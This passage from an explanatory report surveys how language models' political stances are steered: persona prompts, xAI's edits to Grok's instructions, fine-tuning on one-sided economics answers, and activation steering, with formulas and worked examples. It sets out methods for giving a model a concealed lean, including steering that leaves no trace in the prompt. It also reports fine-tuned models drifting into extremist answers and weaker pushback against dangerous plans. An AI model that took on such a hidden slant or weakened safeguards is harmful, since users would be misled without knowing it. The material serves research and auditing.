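Neutral answers nearly vanished under the extreme persona, so they don't explain the effect. Safety training might limit how extreme the models' answers get, or the models might have had little room left to move, since they were already within about 8 points of the end of the scale on average. Bućan and colleagues also leave open that the questionnaire or the wording of the prompt is responsible. A questionnaire could produce the effect if some of its items describe moderate reforms. For example, a revolutionary who wants to abolish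 wage labour might reject a higher minimum wage as a half-measure, and that answer would be scored as a move to the right.

The counts are descriptive, and Bućan and colleagues don't treat them as proof that any particular model reverses. Still, the counts give little reason to expect more heated language to produce closer adherence. Stating positions one by one, as line 3 of the *Courier*'s prompt does, may be more useful for a newspaper.

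### Economic and social positions move together

The *Courier* asked for a stance on trade and gave no instructions on immigration or religion, but its assistant's answers on those topics might change too. In the main audit, personas that described only an economic position also shifted models' answers on the society axis, so the answers clustered around two familiar combinations of views, the progressive left and the traditional right.

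Bućan and colleagues followed this up with personas that combined an economic position with a position on government power and left out social questions. Across four such personas, the society score still varied by 32 to 62 points, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 83 points for the economic score. The economically right, authoritarian persona put all seven models in the traditional half of the society axis, while the other three left every model in the progressive half.

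Asking for an unusual combination of positions helped only partly. In a second follow-up, the personas named both an economic and a social position. Each model came, on average, 6 to 13 points closer to its target when the combination was familiar (left and progressive, or right and traditional) than when it was unusual (left and traditional, or right and progressive). A free-market, socially liberal newspaper would want the right and progressive combination.

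The quiz could explain part of this, because a single 8values item can count toward several axes. But Debevc and colleagues found a similar difficulty with the Political Compass, where no proposition affects both coordinates. They asked eight models to play an authoritarian leftist. Excluding the smallest model, which answered at random, 74% of the economic answers pointed left, but only 48% of the social answers pointed in the authoritarian direction, about what chance would give. The models almost never refused. One argued against "an eye for an eye", saying society should reform offenders and address the causes of crime, which is a left-wing answer but not an authoritarian one.

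Two questionnaires with different scoring rules therefore give similar results, though neither shows whether the cause is the training text, later safety training or the way the questionnaires group views. Whatever the cause, a prompt about tariffs can change answers about other subjects, so an operator who cares about those answers has to specify them and then test them.

### A newspaper's voice

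A newspaper's voice includes more than its positions. *From Style to Cultural Calibration* compares *The New York Times*'s coverage of China from 2020 to 2024 with matching articles generated by GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3 Flash. It treats the newspaper's voice as a set of layers and examines which of them a prompt can reproduce.

Subject matter was the easiest layer to reproduce. Different desks of a newspaper, such as foreign and business, write about different people, places and organisations, and the models reproduced those differences without special prompting. Emotional tone was harder. Prompting partly recovered the ranking of the desks by tone, but no prompt brought the foreign desk's overall tone on target.

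A manual reading of the articles also found that the generated pieces looked like plausible journalism but had fewer specific reported details, less friction in the story and less critical coverage of politics. No style instruction can supply reported details, because they come from reporters talking to people. A prompt that demands vivid details without providing any can lead the model to make them up. The *Courier*'s line 4, which asks for an opening with an affected person, carries this risk unless a journalist supplies the person.

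The study covers one newspaper, one country as its subject and two fairly small models, and it does not directly examine economic editorials. But it suggests that a model can sound like a publication before it matches the publication's judgement.

### How xAI changed Grok's instructions

Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, is the best-documented case of a company steering a public product through its system prompt. Musk had complained since its launch in 2023 that its answers were too "woke". An employee acting alone added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa to the prompt in May 2025, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Grok repeated the idea publicly until xAI disabled the addition. Another update that spring added an instruction not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media.

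In June, a user on Musk's social network X objected when Grok said that right-wing violence in the United States tended to be more deadly. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that in early July xAI added instructions to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" views as long as they had support. Soon afterwards, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and temporarily withdrew the prompt. On July 11, it told Grok to be more independent and not to blindly trust secondary sources such as the mainstream media. On July 15, it brought back an earlier prompt that again permitted politically incorrect answers.

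*The New York Times* tested the effect of these edits by putting 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok through its developer interface, with the system prompts xAI had used at different times. By July 11, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, according to a *Times* passage reproduced by FlowingData, a data visualisation site. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. That is at least 21 answers moving right and roughly 14 moving left, so the leftward moves offset much of the shift to the right.

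The split also differs from the pattern in Bućan and colleagues' audit, where economic and social answers moved together. One difference is that xAI's edits were rules about tone and sources, closer to lines 4 and 5 of the *Courier*'s prompt, and didn't give the model a conservative persona to imitate.

Rules like these can change factual answers. Under its May 16 prompt, Grok declined to answer without "neutral statistics" when asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the July 6 prompt, it answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents. The June answer had been about how deadly the violence was, and several studies support its claim, according to The Decoder. Deaths and incidents are different measures, so a model can name a different side depending on which measure it uses, and both answers can be true.

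The *Times* also put the same questions to "Unprompted Grok", a version for businesses that runs without xAI's editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. Most of the public chatbot's slant in mid-2025 therefore seems to have come from the prompt.

Grok 4, which xAI released that July, acquired a stance in another way. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) reported that it frequently looked up Musk's positions before responding. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, xAI said that when a user asked "What do you think?", the model's reasoning was that an AI has no opinions of its own but that xAI had built it, so it searched for what the company or Musk had said. xAI added a line to the prompt telling the model to base its answers on independent analysis, not on the stated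 beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

According to xAI, nobody had instructed the model to agree with its owner, but naming the company was enough to make it do so once it could search the web. The first line of the *Courier*'s prompt names the newspaper, so an assistant with a search tool could also look up what the paper's owner has said about tariffs.

### Grok in late 2026

Grok still differs from its competitors, but not simply by being more right-wing. The Chalmers-led study had six models do 77 kinds of writing task, from essays to social media posts, on 107 proposals from the 2026 Swedish election campaign. It worded each request in three ways (neutral, in favour and against), which produced 148,302 texts. The researchers scored each model's neutrally prompted texts on each proposal from −2 (against) to +2 (for) and correlated the scores between models. The average correlation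 with the other models was 0.63 for Grok 4.3 and between 0.77 and 0.82 for the rest.

Grok stood out on migration, crime and gender. On requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, it scored +1.22, while the other five averaged −0.03. It leaned against introducing a third legal gender (−0.46, compared with +0.83) and strongly for repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act (+1.92, compared with +0.79). A general tendency to agree can't explain this pattern, because the conservative answer is "no" to the first gender proposal and "yes" to the second.

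The centre-left Social Democrats were numerically the closest party to all six models, even Grok. Grok was almost exactly as close to the centre-right Moderates, with an average distance of 1.49 from each party. None of the differences between parties was statistically significant for any model after correction for multiple comparisons. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), co-author Moa Johansson connects Grok's results with Musk's stated wish for a model closer to his own views. That is plausible, but the study measured only the texts and can't show what xAI did to produce them.

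The topics are nearly the reverse of those in 2025, when Grok's prompts moved it right on economics and often left on social issues. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because the *Times* measured changes in one model over time and the Swedish study measured differences between models in another country. Which issues set Grok apart also depends a good deal on the test. In Bućan and colleagues' audit, the unsteered Grok 4.3 was the only model slightly on the market side of the economic axis (45.8, where 50 is the middle), but it was still in the progressive half on society.

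Researchers at the design studio Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 US midterm races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok picked the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT picked the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). OpenAI objected that the test used the developer interface and doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The prompt also ruled out hedging, which a cautious model would normally do, so the percentages exaggerate how partisan an ordinary answer would be.

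Grok's choices seem to have depended heavily on its sources. Its searches returned a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%, alongside nonpartisan sites. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases when it had no web access. An operator who wants to control such a model's stance may therefore have to control its search results as well as its instructions.

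*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Posztos, 2026) compared biographies of 1,614 American politicians in Grokipedia, Grok's online encyclopedia, with those in Wikipedia. For nine in ten Republicans, but only about half of Democrats, the Grokipedia version read as if a more conservative author had written it. Posztos concludes that Grokipedia moves the most conservative politicians' biographies further right and the most liberal ones' further left, rather than favouring a party.

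Grok has also done badly on accuracy. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports a study in which Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 52% of Grok's answers on elections contained a factual error, compared with nearly 36% for all four chatbots together. Grok's biased answers mostly tilted right, while the others' tilted left. These results don't show whether steering caused the errors, because the chatbots differ in many other ways, including their training and their sources. Isolating the effect of a stance would require testing the same model with and without it.

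It isn't clear how much of Grok's current lean still comes from instructions. In 2025 the version without xAI's editorial prompt resembled its competitors. In the Swedish study, Grok 4.3 received only the writing task, but its texts still differed from those of its competitors. xAI may have trained the lean into the model's weights, or it may add instructions that outsiders don't see. Convovo's researchers noticed such instructions in some of their Grok requests, according to Begeek, so even a test through the developer interface may not show how the model behaves without a prompt.

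## Steering by fine-tuning on one-sided economics answers

A developer can train a stance into a model's weights so that it doesn't depend on a prompt. A few hundred question-and-answer pairs are enough to shift the stance of even a large commercial model. The stance is hard to confine to economics, because training on economics also changes the model's answers about crime, the environment and music.

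### How the training works

Suppose the free-trade *Harbour Courier* decides to fine-tune its assistant. It collects a few hundred economics questions and has a writer, or another language model, answer each one from the paper's position. It sets some questions aside for testing. Software then takes the remaining pairs and adjusts the model's weights to make each prepared answer more probable. This is supervised fine-tuning. If $x$ is a question and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of its prepared answer, the training reduces the loss

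$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

If the next word in the prepared answer is "hurt" and the model assigns it a probability of 0.3, that word adds −ln 0.3, or about 1.2, to the sum. Raising the probability to 0.6 cuts this to about 0.5. The loss is computed only on the prepared answers, so it doesn't penalise weight changes that also alter what the model writes about policing.

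Preference training is a variant that uses two answers to each question. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

### Early demonstrations

*The Political Preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024) showed that supervised fine-tuning on modest amounts of politically aligned text could move a model to a chosen place on the political spectrum. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) used an LLM judge to assess policy recommendations for the United States from two such models, Leftwing GPT and Rightwing GPT, and found them mostly consistent with each model's intended side.

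Fine-tuning a model on partisan answers about one subject can also shift its answers about others. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and the small open model Llama 2 7B on about 1,000 partisan answers to questions on a single topic. Training GPT-3.5 on right-leaning answers about race, for example, also made its answers about science strongly right-leaning. For Llama, 100 left-leaning or right-leaning answers about gender were enough to shift its lean on economics and race. The researchers prompted the models for responses that reflected "a distinct political ideology", so the scores probably overstate how partisan these models would sound in ordinary use.

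In *PoliTune*, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) tried supervised training and preference training on two small open models, using posts from Truth Social for the right and from Reddit for the left. Supervised training on the raw posts shifted the models politically but also taught them to write like social media users. Preference training on answers written by a larger model produced more coherent text. In one right-leaning pair about judging the credibility of sources, the preferred answer relies on think tanks and outlets that share the writer's values, while the rejected answer cross-checks several reputable outlets. A pair like this trains the model to check facts less, and it would have the same effect if the preferred answer relied on left-wing think tanks.

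Fine-tuning can also steer models toward positions more specific than left or right. *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2025) trained three open models toward five positions, from progressive left to conservative right, using data that included statements by real politicians. Also naming the position in the prompt had little further effect.

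### Two hundred economics questions

*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) is the most detailed study of one-sided economics training. The researchers prepared three sets of answers to the same 200 economics questions, one right-leaning, one left-leaning and one balanced, all in dry academic prose. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set.

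One question is what determines the best tax base for raising revenue. The right-leaning answer favours taxing consumption and says high rates on capital and top earners often reduce revenue. The left-leaning answer favours taxing capital and wealth and says well-designed taxes on them can work without massive avoidance. The balanced answer weighs efficiency, fairness and administrative cost, and notes that estimates vary.

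Graham and colleagues call the answers factually defensible, but the checks they describe were for keeping the answers on topic. An economist could probably defend either one-sided answer with selected studies. But the two answers make conflicting claims about what happens when a government taxes the rich more heavily, which is a contested empirical question. So the training taught each model one side's reading of the evidence as well as that side's values.

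To measure the effect, an LLM judge scored answers from 0 (right) to 1 (left). For any one prompt, scored on a dimension such as social values, the shift is

$$\Delta = \bar{s}_{\text{after}} - \bar{s}_{\text{before}}$$

where the two terms are the model's average scores over repeated answers, after and before fine-tuning. A negative number is a move to the right. On 25 economics questions kept out of the training, for example, GPT-4.1 averaged 0.54 before training and 0.31 after the right-leaning training, a shift of −0.23.

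The researchers compared fine-tuning with prompting. They put five of the training questions and answers in the system prompt of the original GPT-4.1 and told it to keep the same style, perspective and values on all topics, not just economics. This instruction favors prompting in the comparison, because the fine-tuned models never received it.

| Average shift | Right, fine-tuned | Right, five examples | Left, fine-tuned | Left, five examples |
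|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics (held-out questions) | −0.23 | −0.22 | +0.26 | +0.22 |
| Criminal justice | −0.31 | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.19 |
| Environment and nature | −0.22 | −0.11 | +0.19 | +0.15 |
| Cultural taste | −0.11 | −0.04 | +0.21 | +0.15 |
| All ten topics outside economics | −0.20 | −0.01 | +0.20 | +0.15 |

Within economics, five examples alone shifted the model nearly as much as fine-tuning on 200. Outside economics, fine-tuning had a larger effect than the examples, mainly when the answers leaned right. The five left-leaning examples produced about three quarters of the shift that left-leaning fine-tuning did, while the five right-leaning examples produced almost no shift. One possible reason is that GPT-4.1 already leans left, so left-leaning answers about tax fit its default position on other subjects. The right-leaning answers may look like an economist's views on economics,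 with no bearing on other subjects.

Graham and colleagues suggest putting a few examples in a prompt to predict, with little compute, how fine-tuning will shift a model. These predictions can be wrong. In the table, right-leaning examples moved GPT-4.1 slightly to the left on criminal justice, while right-leaning training moved it further to the right there than on any other topic.

The comparison between prompting and training also depends on the kind of prompt. When the researchers instead asked the model to play a market-minded economist, its economics answers shifted by −0.35, more than with training. The left-wing counterpart shifted them by only +0.13, half the effect of training. The researchers set this method aside because it seemed to change the tone of the answers more than the views in them. They may be right, but a newspaper that wants a free-market voice on economics and no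 other changes could reasonably start with a prompt.

### How far the stance spreads

The shifts were largest on political topics but extended to questions about holidays and food. Answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed. The right-trained model also became more likely to choose right as a direction, for instance at a fork in the road (49% of the time, up from 44.5%), and the left-trained model became less likely to (36%). Choices between east and west didn't change. This looks more like word association than ideology, and the researchers also think the effect may be shallow.

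Rewriting the training answers in ChatGPT's usual tone, without changing their content, reduced the average shift outside economics from −0.20 to −0.13 on the right and from +0.19 to +0.16 on the left.

The researchers also trained GPT-4.1 on 62 practical business and finance questions with answers slanted to one side or the other, which shifted the model about three quarters as far as the academic sets did. Fifty answers in the voice of a human resources consultant focused on diversity and inclusion moved it left by 0.15, nearly as far as the left-leaning economics set in the same comparison (0.17). A company that fine-tunes a model on its own in-house advice could therefore give it a political lean without intending to or noticing.

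Graham and colleagues call this *ideological generalisation*. They propose that the training answers imply a certain kind of person, and that the fine-tuned model then answers other questions as that person would. Their music experiments fit this explanation. Training on 100 answers from a country music fan with conservative tastes moved GPT-4.1 to the right on politics, and training on answers from a progressive fan of hip-hop and indie moved it to the left.

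A similar experiment with sports had a different result. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5 32B to name favourite teams from the American South and another to name teams from coastal states. Terry expected the Southern copy to become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal. Instead, both copies' political answers changed in much the same way, with no clear direction. For instance, both became more supportive of gun rights and of abortion. Some of their explanations were incoherent.

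The training answers in that study were bare team names, such as "Clemson football", which reveal much less about a speaker than a paragraph on why country music feels real. Terry also suggests that the models may have learned only to state opinions, since every training answer did so and the original model usually denied having any. This is consistent with Wachter and colleagues' finding that their fine-tuned versions of ChatGPT almost stopped avoiding political questions. A change in political answers after fine-tuning therefore does not by itself show that the model has picked up an ideology. The change also has to be in the direction of the training data, as it was in the economics experiments.

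### Balanced answers also moved the model

Fine-tuning on the balanced economics set moved GPT-4.1 to the right on all ten outside topics, by 0.05 on average. Graham and colleagues conclude that balanced economics still has right-leaning implications relative to GPT-4.1's starting point. But the shift may have a simpler explanation, because training a left-leaning model to give balanced answers ought to move it right even if the training data had no lean. On the held-out economics questions, the model went from 0.54 to 0.50, the exact middle of the judge's scale.

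The balanced model is also a useful control because it went through the same kind of training without a one-sided stance. The right-leaning and left-leaning sets had nearly equal effects outside economics when measured from the original GPT-4.1 (−0.20 and +0.19), but the left-leaning set had the larger effect when measured from the balanced model (+0.25 against −0.15). The choice of baseline therefore affects which side seems easier to train, as it does with personas.

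### Extreme answers

Some of the fine-tuned models produced extreme material that was not in their training data. The right-trained economics models sometimes endorsed racial pseudoscience, and the left-trained model sometimes gave answers that were open to political violence.

The researchers tested for such answers with 85 prompts they wrote to probe for extreme right-wing views and 85 to probe for extreme left-wing ones, and a judge scored the responses from 0 to 1. The original GPT-4.1 scored 0.09 on the right-wing prompts and 0.11 on the left-wing ones. The right-trained model scored 0.28 and 0.31, and the left-trained model scored 0.17 and 0.37.

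Ideology can't fully explain the more extreme answers, because the right-trained model also became more extreme on the left-wing prompts, and the balanced model scored 0.28 on the right-wing prompts, the same as the right-trained model. Earlier research cited in the paper found that almost any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, and many of these prompts strongly encouraged extreme replies.

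The researchers therefore also asked eight open, non-leading questions, most of them phrased like "What do you think about immigrants?". The original and balanced models never gave an extreme answer, while the right-trained model did so 28% of the time and the left-trained model 1%. This is good evidence that the right-leaning data had an effect that the balanced data didn't, but weaker evidence about which side is more prone to extremes, because all eight questions concerned ethnicity, immigration, gender or sexuality. None was about property or revolution, where left-wing extremism would be more likely to appear.

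### What happened to accuracy

Fine-tuning on economics barely changed the models' scores on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. GPT-4.1 scored 94.6% before training. After training, the right-trained model scored 94.1%, the left-trained model 94.5% and the balanced model 94.8%. This shows that the training didn't damage the models in general, but a model can do arithmetic perfectly and still misreport what studies of a minimum wage found. The study didn't test the models on checkable economic facts.

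The study contains some indirect evidence about factual accuracy. A few of the extreme answers presented discredited claims about race and genetics as fact, so the right-trained models did become less accurate on some questions, but the judge scored extremity and didn't count errors. In another test, a simulated user described a dangerous delusion or plan, such as skipping chemotherapy, and a judge scored how firmly the model pushed back. The original GPT-4.1 scored 0.74. The left-trained and right-trained economics models both scored 0.82, while the model trained on right-leaning business advice scored 0.51.

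In a food-safety experiment, researchers rewrote scientifically accurate answers in the voice of a wellness magazine, aiming to keep the content the same. GPT-4.1 trained on these answers became much more credulous about health in general, and its score for pushing back fell to 0.58. Its arithmetic was unaffected (94.5% on GSM8K). A model can therefore become less truthful after training on true statements, and GSM8K won't reveal it, which should worry anyone relying on defensible training data. The study didn't test economics answers, so whether the same happens with answers about tariffs or wages is an open question.

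### Do the shifts hold up?

GPT-4.1 itself was the judge in these experiments, so the checks that don't use a judge matter more. In one of them, the models chose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning option on 159 questions. The right-trained model picked the left-leaning option 23% of the time, the balanced model 60% and the left-trained model 84%.

Another check used OpinionsQA, which contains 1,506 Pew Research Center survey questions with Americans' answers. The researchers measured how closely each model's answers matched those of Democrats and subtracted the same figure for Republicans. The original GPT-4.1 scored +0.047, somewhat closer to Democrats. Left-leaning training raised the score to +0.072, while right-leaning training lowered it to +0.008, which left the model about equally close to both parties. These shifts are in the same directions as the judge's scores, but the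 right-trained model looks much more moderate on this measure than in its extreme answers.

The effect was also weaker on Gemma 3 12B, a smaller open model from Google. The left-leaning set moved it by +0.087 and the right-leaning set by only −0.039. The balanced set moved it by −0.060, further right than the right-leaning set. Gemma started at 0.58, so the balanced training again moved the model toward the middle of the scale, to 0.52.

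In the forced-choice test, however, Gemma's results came out in the expected order. The share of left-leaning choices was 39% before training, 32% after balanced training, 21% after right-leaning training and 46% after left-leaning training. Before training, the judge rated Gemma left of centre, but most of its forced choices were right-leaning. The direction of the training effect is fairly certain, but its size depends heavily on the model and the measure.

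### Keeping the stance on its subject

One remedy is to mix the one-sided answers with ordinary training data. Graham and colleagues retrained GPT-4.1 on the 200 economics answers plus 200 generic ones about programming, productivity and everyday tasks. With the left-leaning set, the average shift outside economics shrank by about half, to +0.10, but was still statistically significant on all ten topics. With the right-leaning set, it shrank to −0.02 and remained significant only on the environment and science. The researchers attribute the difference to GPT-4.1's own leftward lean, which returns when the one-sided answers are diluted.

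They also report that mixing reduced extreme answers from the right-trained model but made no difference to the left-trained one. The left-trained result means little, because the comparison uses only the right-wing prompts, on which that model was no more extreme than the original even without mixing. The mixing results also cover only topics outside economics, so they don't show how much of the intended economic stance the models kept. Mixing would be no use to the *Courier* if it also removed that stance.

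Much heavier dilution doesn't always prevent a shift on other topics either. Chen and colleagues mixed 1,000 partisan answers about gender with about 52,000 general-purpose ones and still found a substantial shift in Llama 2's lean on other topics. Dilution may have helped less because their partisan answers were openly about political questions and five times as numerous as the economics answers.

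In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead restricted which parts of the model the training could change. They made left-leaning and right-leaning versions of a model for each of six topics and compared the activations of individual neurons, the small units that make up a layer. About 4% of neurons differed strongly between the two versions on every topic. When they copied those neurons' activations from a right-leaning model into the original, its answers moved right across all topics. So they froze these neurons and fine-tuned the rest.

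For Llama 3.1 8B trained on right-leaning economics answers, freezing selected neurons reduced the paper's measure of spread to other topics from 0.68 to 0.44. Freezing randomly chosen neurons didn't help (0.72). Across all six training topics, the measure fell from 0.63 to 0.42 on average. The paper reports a reduction of about 20%, apparently referring to the absolute drop of 0.21, which is about a third of the original spread. The model's stance on the trained topic still shifted as intended. However, most of the spread remained, and the method requires direct access to the model's weights. A customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service can mix in other data but can't freeze selected neurons.

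## Steering by changing activations or word probabilities

Anyone who runs an open model on their own machines can change its stance while it is writing, without retraining it. Activation steering changes the model's activations, while contrastive decoding exaggerates a prompt's effect on the probabilities of the next word. Both methods have a strength setting, so an operator can strengthen or weaken a stance by changing one number. Customers of a closed model such as GPT-4.1 generally can't use either method, because both require access to the model's internal numbers. The company that runs the model has that access, and if it steered the activations, the system prompt would show no sign of it.

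### Finding a direction

In Llama 3.1 8B, each token has a main list of 4,096 activations, which 32 layers update in turn. Each layer has 32 attention heads, or 1,024 in all, that do part of this updating. A head gathers information from earlier tokens and adds it to the current token's list. For example, at the word "it" in "The tariff failed because it was too low", a head may add information from "tariff".

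The simplest way to find a political direction in these numbers is to take the difference of means. A researcher runs texts from two sides through the model, averages the activations for each side, and subtracts one average from the other.

Suppose a model's state had only two numbers. Two free-trade texts produce the states (4, 6) and (6, 6), which average (5, 6). Two protectionist texts produce (1, 3) and (3, 1), which average (2, 2). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). While the model writes, the software computes for each token

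$$\text{new state} = \text{old state} + \text{strength} \times \text{direction}$$

With a strength of 2, the state (3, 3) becomes (4.2, 4.6). A state's position along the direction is 0.6 times its first number plus 0.8 times its second, so the state's position moves from 4.2 to 6.2. This takes it past 5.3, the midpoint between the protectionist average of 2.8 and the free-trade average of 7.8. The later layers work from the changed state, and free-trade wording becomes more probable. A strength of −2 would move the state toward protectionism. A strength of 20 would produce (15, 19), which is far from any state that real text produced, and the later layers may turn it into nonsense.

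A linear probe is an alternative for texts that come with scores. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, used DW-NOMINATE scores, which place American legislators between −1 (most liberal) and 1 (most conservative) according to their votes. They prompted models for a statement by each of 552 politicians and recorded the activations $x_i$ of every attention head. For each head, they then found the weights $\theta$ that minimise

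$$\sum_i (y_i - \theta \cdot x_i)^2 + \lambda \lVert \theta \rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ is the politician's score. The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, which helps to keep the probe from fitting quirks of a small sample. The weights then serve as the direction. The software adds it only in the heads whose probes predict best, and scales it by how much each head's activations normally vary. Other studies scale their directions differently, so a strength of 20 in one may be milder than a strength of 2 in another.

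### What the directions pick up

Kim and colleagues fitted probes in Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, and tested them on politicians outside the fitting sample. In each model, predictions from the best attention head had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the politicians' actual scores, compared with about 0.15 for probes fitted to shuffled scores. More flexible, non-linear probes did about as well as linear ones, which supports the idea that the models represent ideology as a direction.

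Much of that 0.85 may reflect only party membership. If two parties are equal in size and their scores don't overlap, a probe that detects only the party and orders the members of each at random would reach 0.75. The probes did better than that, so they also picked up some differences within parties. When the models wrote in the name of 400 news outlets, the same probes predicted human ratings of the outlets' slant with correlations of 0.72 to 0.80, although they had never been fitted to this material.

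Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, fitted probes to what politicians write instead of how they vote, using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. At layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, the probe scored a random Republican tweet above a random Democratic one about 94% of the time, compared with about 72% for the difference of means. But a direction that sorts texts well isn't necessarily the best one for steering. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, steered with the difference of means because earlier research had found it more effective than probe weights.

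A direction fitted to party also combines many subjects. When Tam broke the direction down into narrower features, one of the strongest responded to Republican tweets about the tax authority, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy policy. Another responded to Democratic tweets about voting rights. None of these studies fitted a direction to economic stance alone. To do that for trade, the *Harbour Courier* would need texts that differ on trade and match on everything else. It might not need many, since Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, used 100 pairs of texts to build each direction for properties such as sentiment and readability.

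### What steering does to the text

Kim and colleagues steered their three models while the models wrote about nine issues, including abortion, immigration and climate change but not wages or trade. They varied the steering strength from −30 (liberal) to 30 (conservative) and the number of steered heads from 16 to 96, which produced 1,134 texts. GPT-4o rated the politics of each text on a seven-point scale. On a sample of 21 texts, its ratings agreed closely with the average rating from ten human raters.

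With at least 64 heads steered, the correlation between steering strength and rating was 0.61 for Llama 2, 0.40 for Mistral and 0.38 for Vicuna. The method shifts all three models in the intended direction, but fairly imprecisely. In Llama 2, steering the first 21 layers changed the politics of the text (a correlation of 0.54), while steering the last 11 did not (−0.02).

Some of the steered text contradicted itself. At strength 20, Llama 2 wrote that people should be able to marry someone of any gender, and then that marriage should be between a man and a woman.

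The study's example closest to economics was the 2023 strike by the United Auto Workers, which happened after Llama 2's training data ended. The researchers put a list of facts about the strike in the prompt. Without steering, the model mostly repeated them. Steered left, it described the strike as part of a struggle for workers' rights. Steered right, it wrote one sentence calling the strike unnecessary and saying the unions should have restrained their demands. That sentence left out all the facts about the strike, so it contained no errors about them.

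Tam tested 150 prompts, including "Raising the minimum wage to $15 would". When steered left, Llama 3.1 8B cited a study by the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute and said the rise would increase earnings for about 41 million workers. When steered right, it cited a study by the libertarian Cato Institute and said the rise would cost the average family about $1,200 a year, largely through lost low-skilled jobs. So steering changed the effects the model reported, not just how much weight it gave them. Tam doesn't report whether either study exists.

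Steering also changed the answers to some questions that weren't explicitly political. When asked for the best places to move to, the model listed Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle if steered left, and cheaper cities such as Oklahoma City and Omaha if steered right. Its advice on home energy barely changed.

Two of the five partisan prompts in the main set of examples don't fit Tam's description of the effects as systematic and predictable. Steering in either direction produced arguments against repealing Obamacare. Leftward steering produced a warning against enlarging the Supreme Court, an idea associated with Democrats, while rightward steering produced a defence of its legality.

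Tam also tried removing the partisan component by setting the state's position along the direction to zero. This produced a balanced sentence about higher pay, higher labour costs and possible job losses on the minimum wage, but a conservative argument on Medicare for All. Tam suggests that other directions may also carry partisanship, or that later layers may restore it. Another possible reason is that zero need not be the midpoint between the two stances. In the two-number example, removing the component would move the state from 4.2 to 0, beyond the protectionist average of 2.8.

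### Other languages and other tasks

A direction derived from English text also works in other languages, though with some drawbacks. Gurgurov and colleagues derived one from 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative English texts and added it in 256 attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B while the model took the Political Compass Test. The model's position moved toward the target under all 11 phrasings of the English prompt, and its answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French also shifted.

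But in some languages the model often failed to give a usable answer. At a strength of 25, leftward steering in Turkish raised the average number of unusable answers from 0.6 to 32.8 out of 62, while rightward steering produced almost none. In Romanian, rightward steering produced more unusable answers (25.6) than leftward steering (4.5). In English the number never exceeded 1.4. The Turkish and Romanian shifts are less certain than the English ones because a position calculated from about half the answers isn't comparable with one calculated from all of them.

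Steering that changes what a model writes may not change its other political behaviour in the same way. Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, used Kim and colleagues' method to find directions in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, then tested them on other tasks. One task was to classify 240 political statements as leaning liberal or conservative. Llama 2 labelled most of the statements conservative when steered left and most of them liberal when steered right. Qwen mostly followed this pattern, as if both models were classifying statements relative to their new position. Llama 3.1 mostly did the opposite, labelling more statements liberal when steered left.

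The correlations between strength and average label often had absolute values above 0.8, but each uses only seven averages, one for each strength. They show that the labels changed steadily with strength, but they don't measure how large the change was.

Steering changed simulated votes much less. Zhang asked the models how a liberal and a conservative would each vote in a choice between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. All three models chose Biden for the liberal voter at almost every steering strength. For the conservative voter, Llama 3.1 shifted as expected, Qwen barely moved, and Llama 2 chose Biden *more* often when steered right. Zhang suggests that voting depends on other representations, or that safety training counteracts the steering. The question may also explain part of the result, because it specifies the voter's politics, so a model should give much the same answer whatever its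 own stance.

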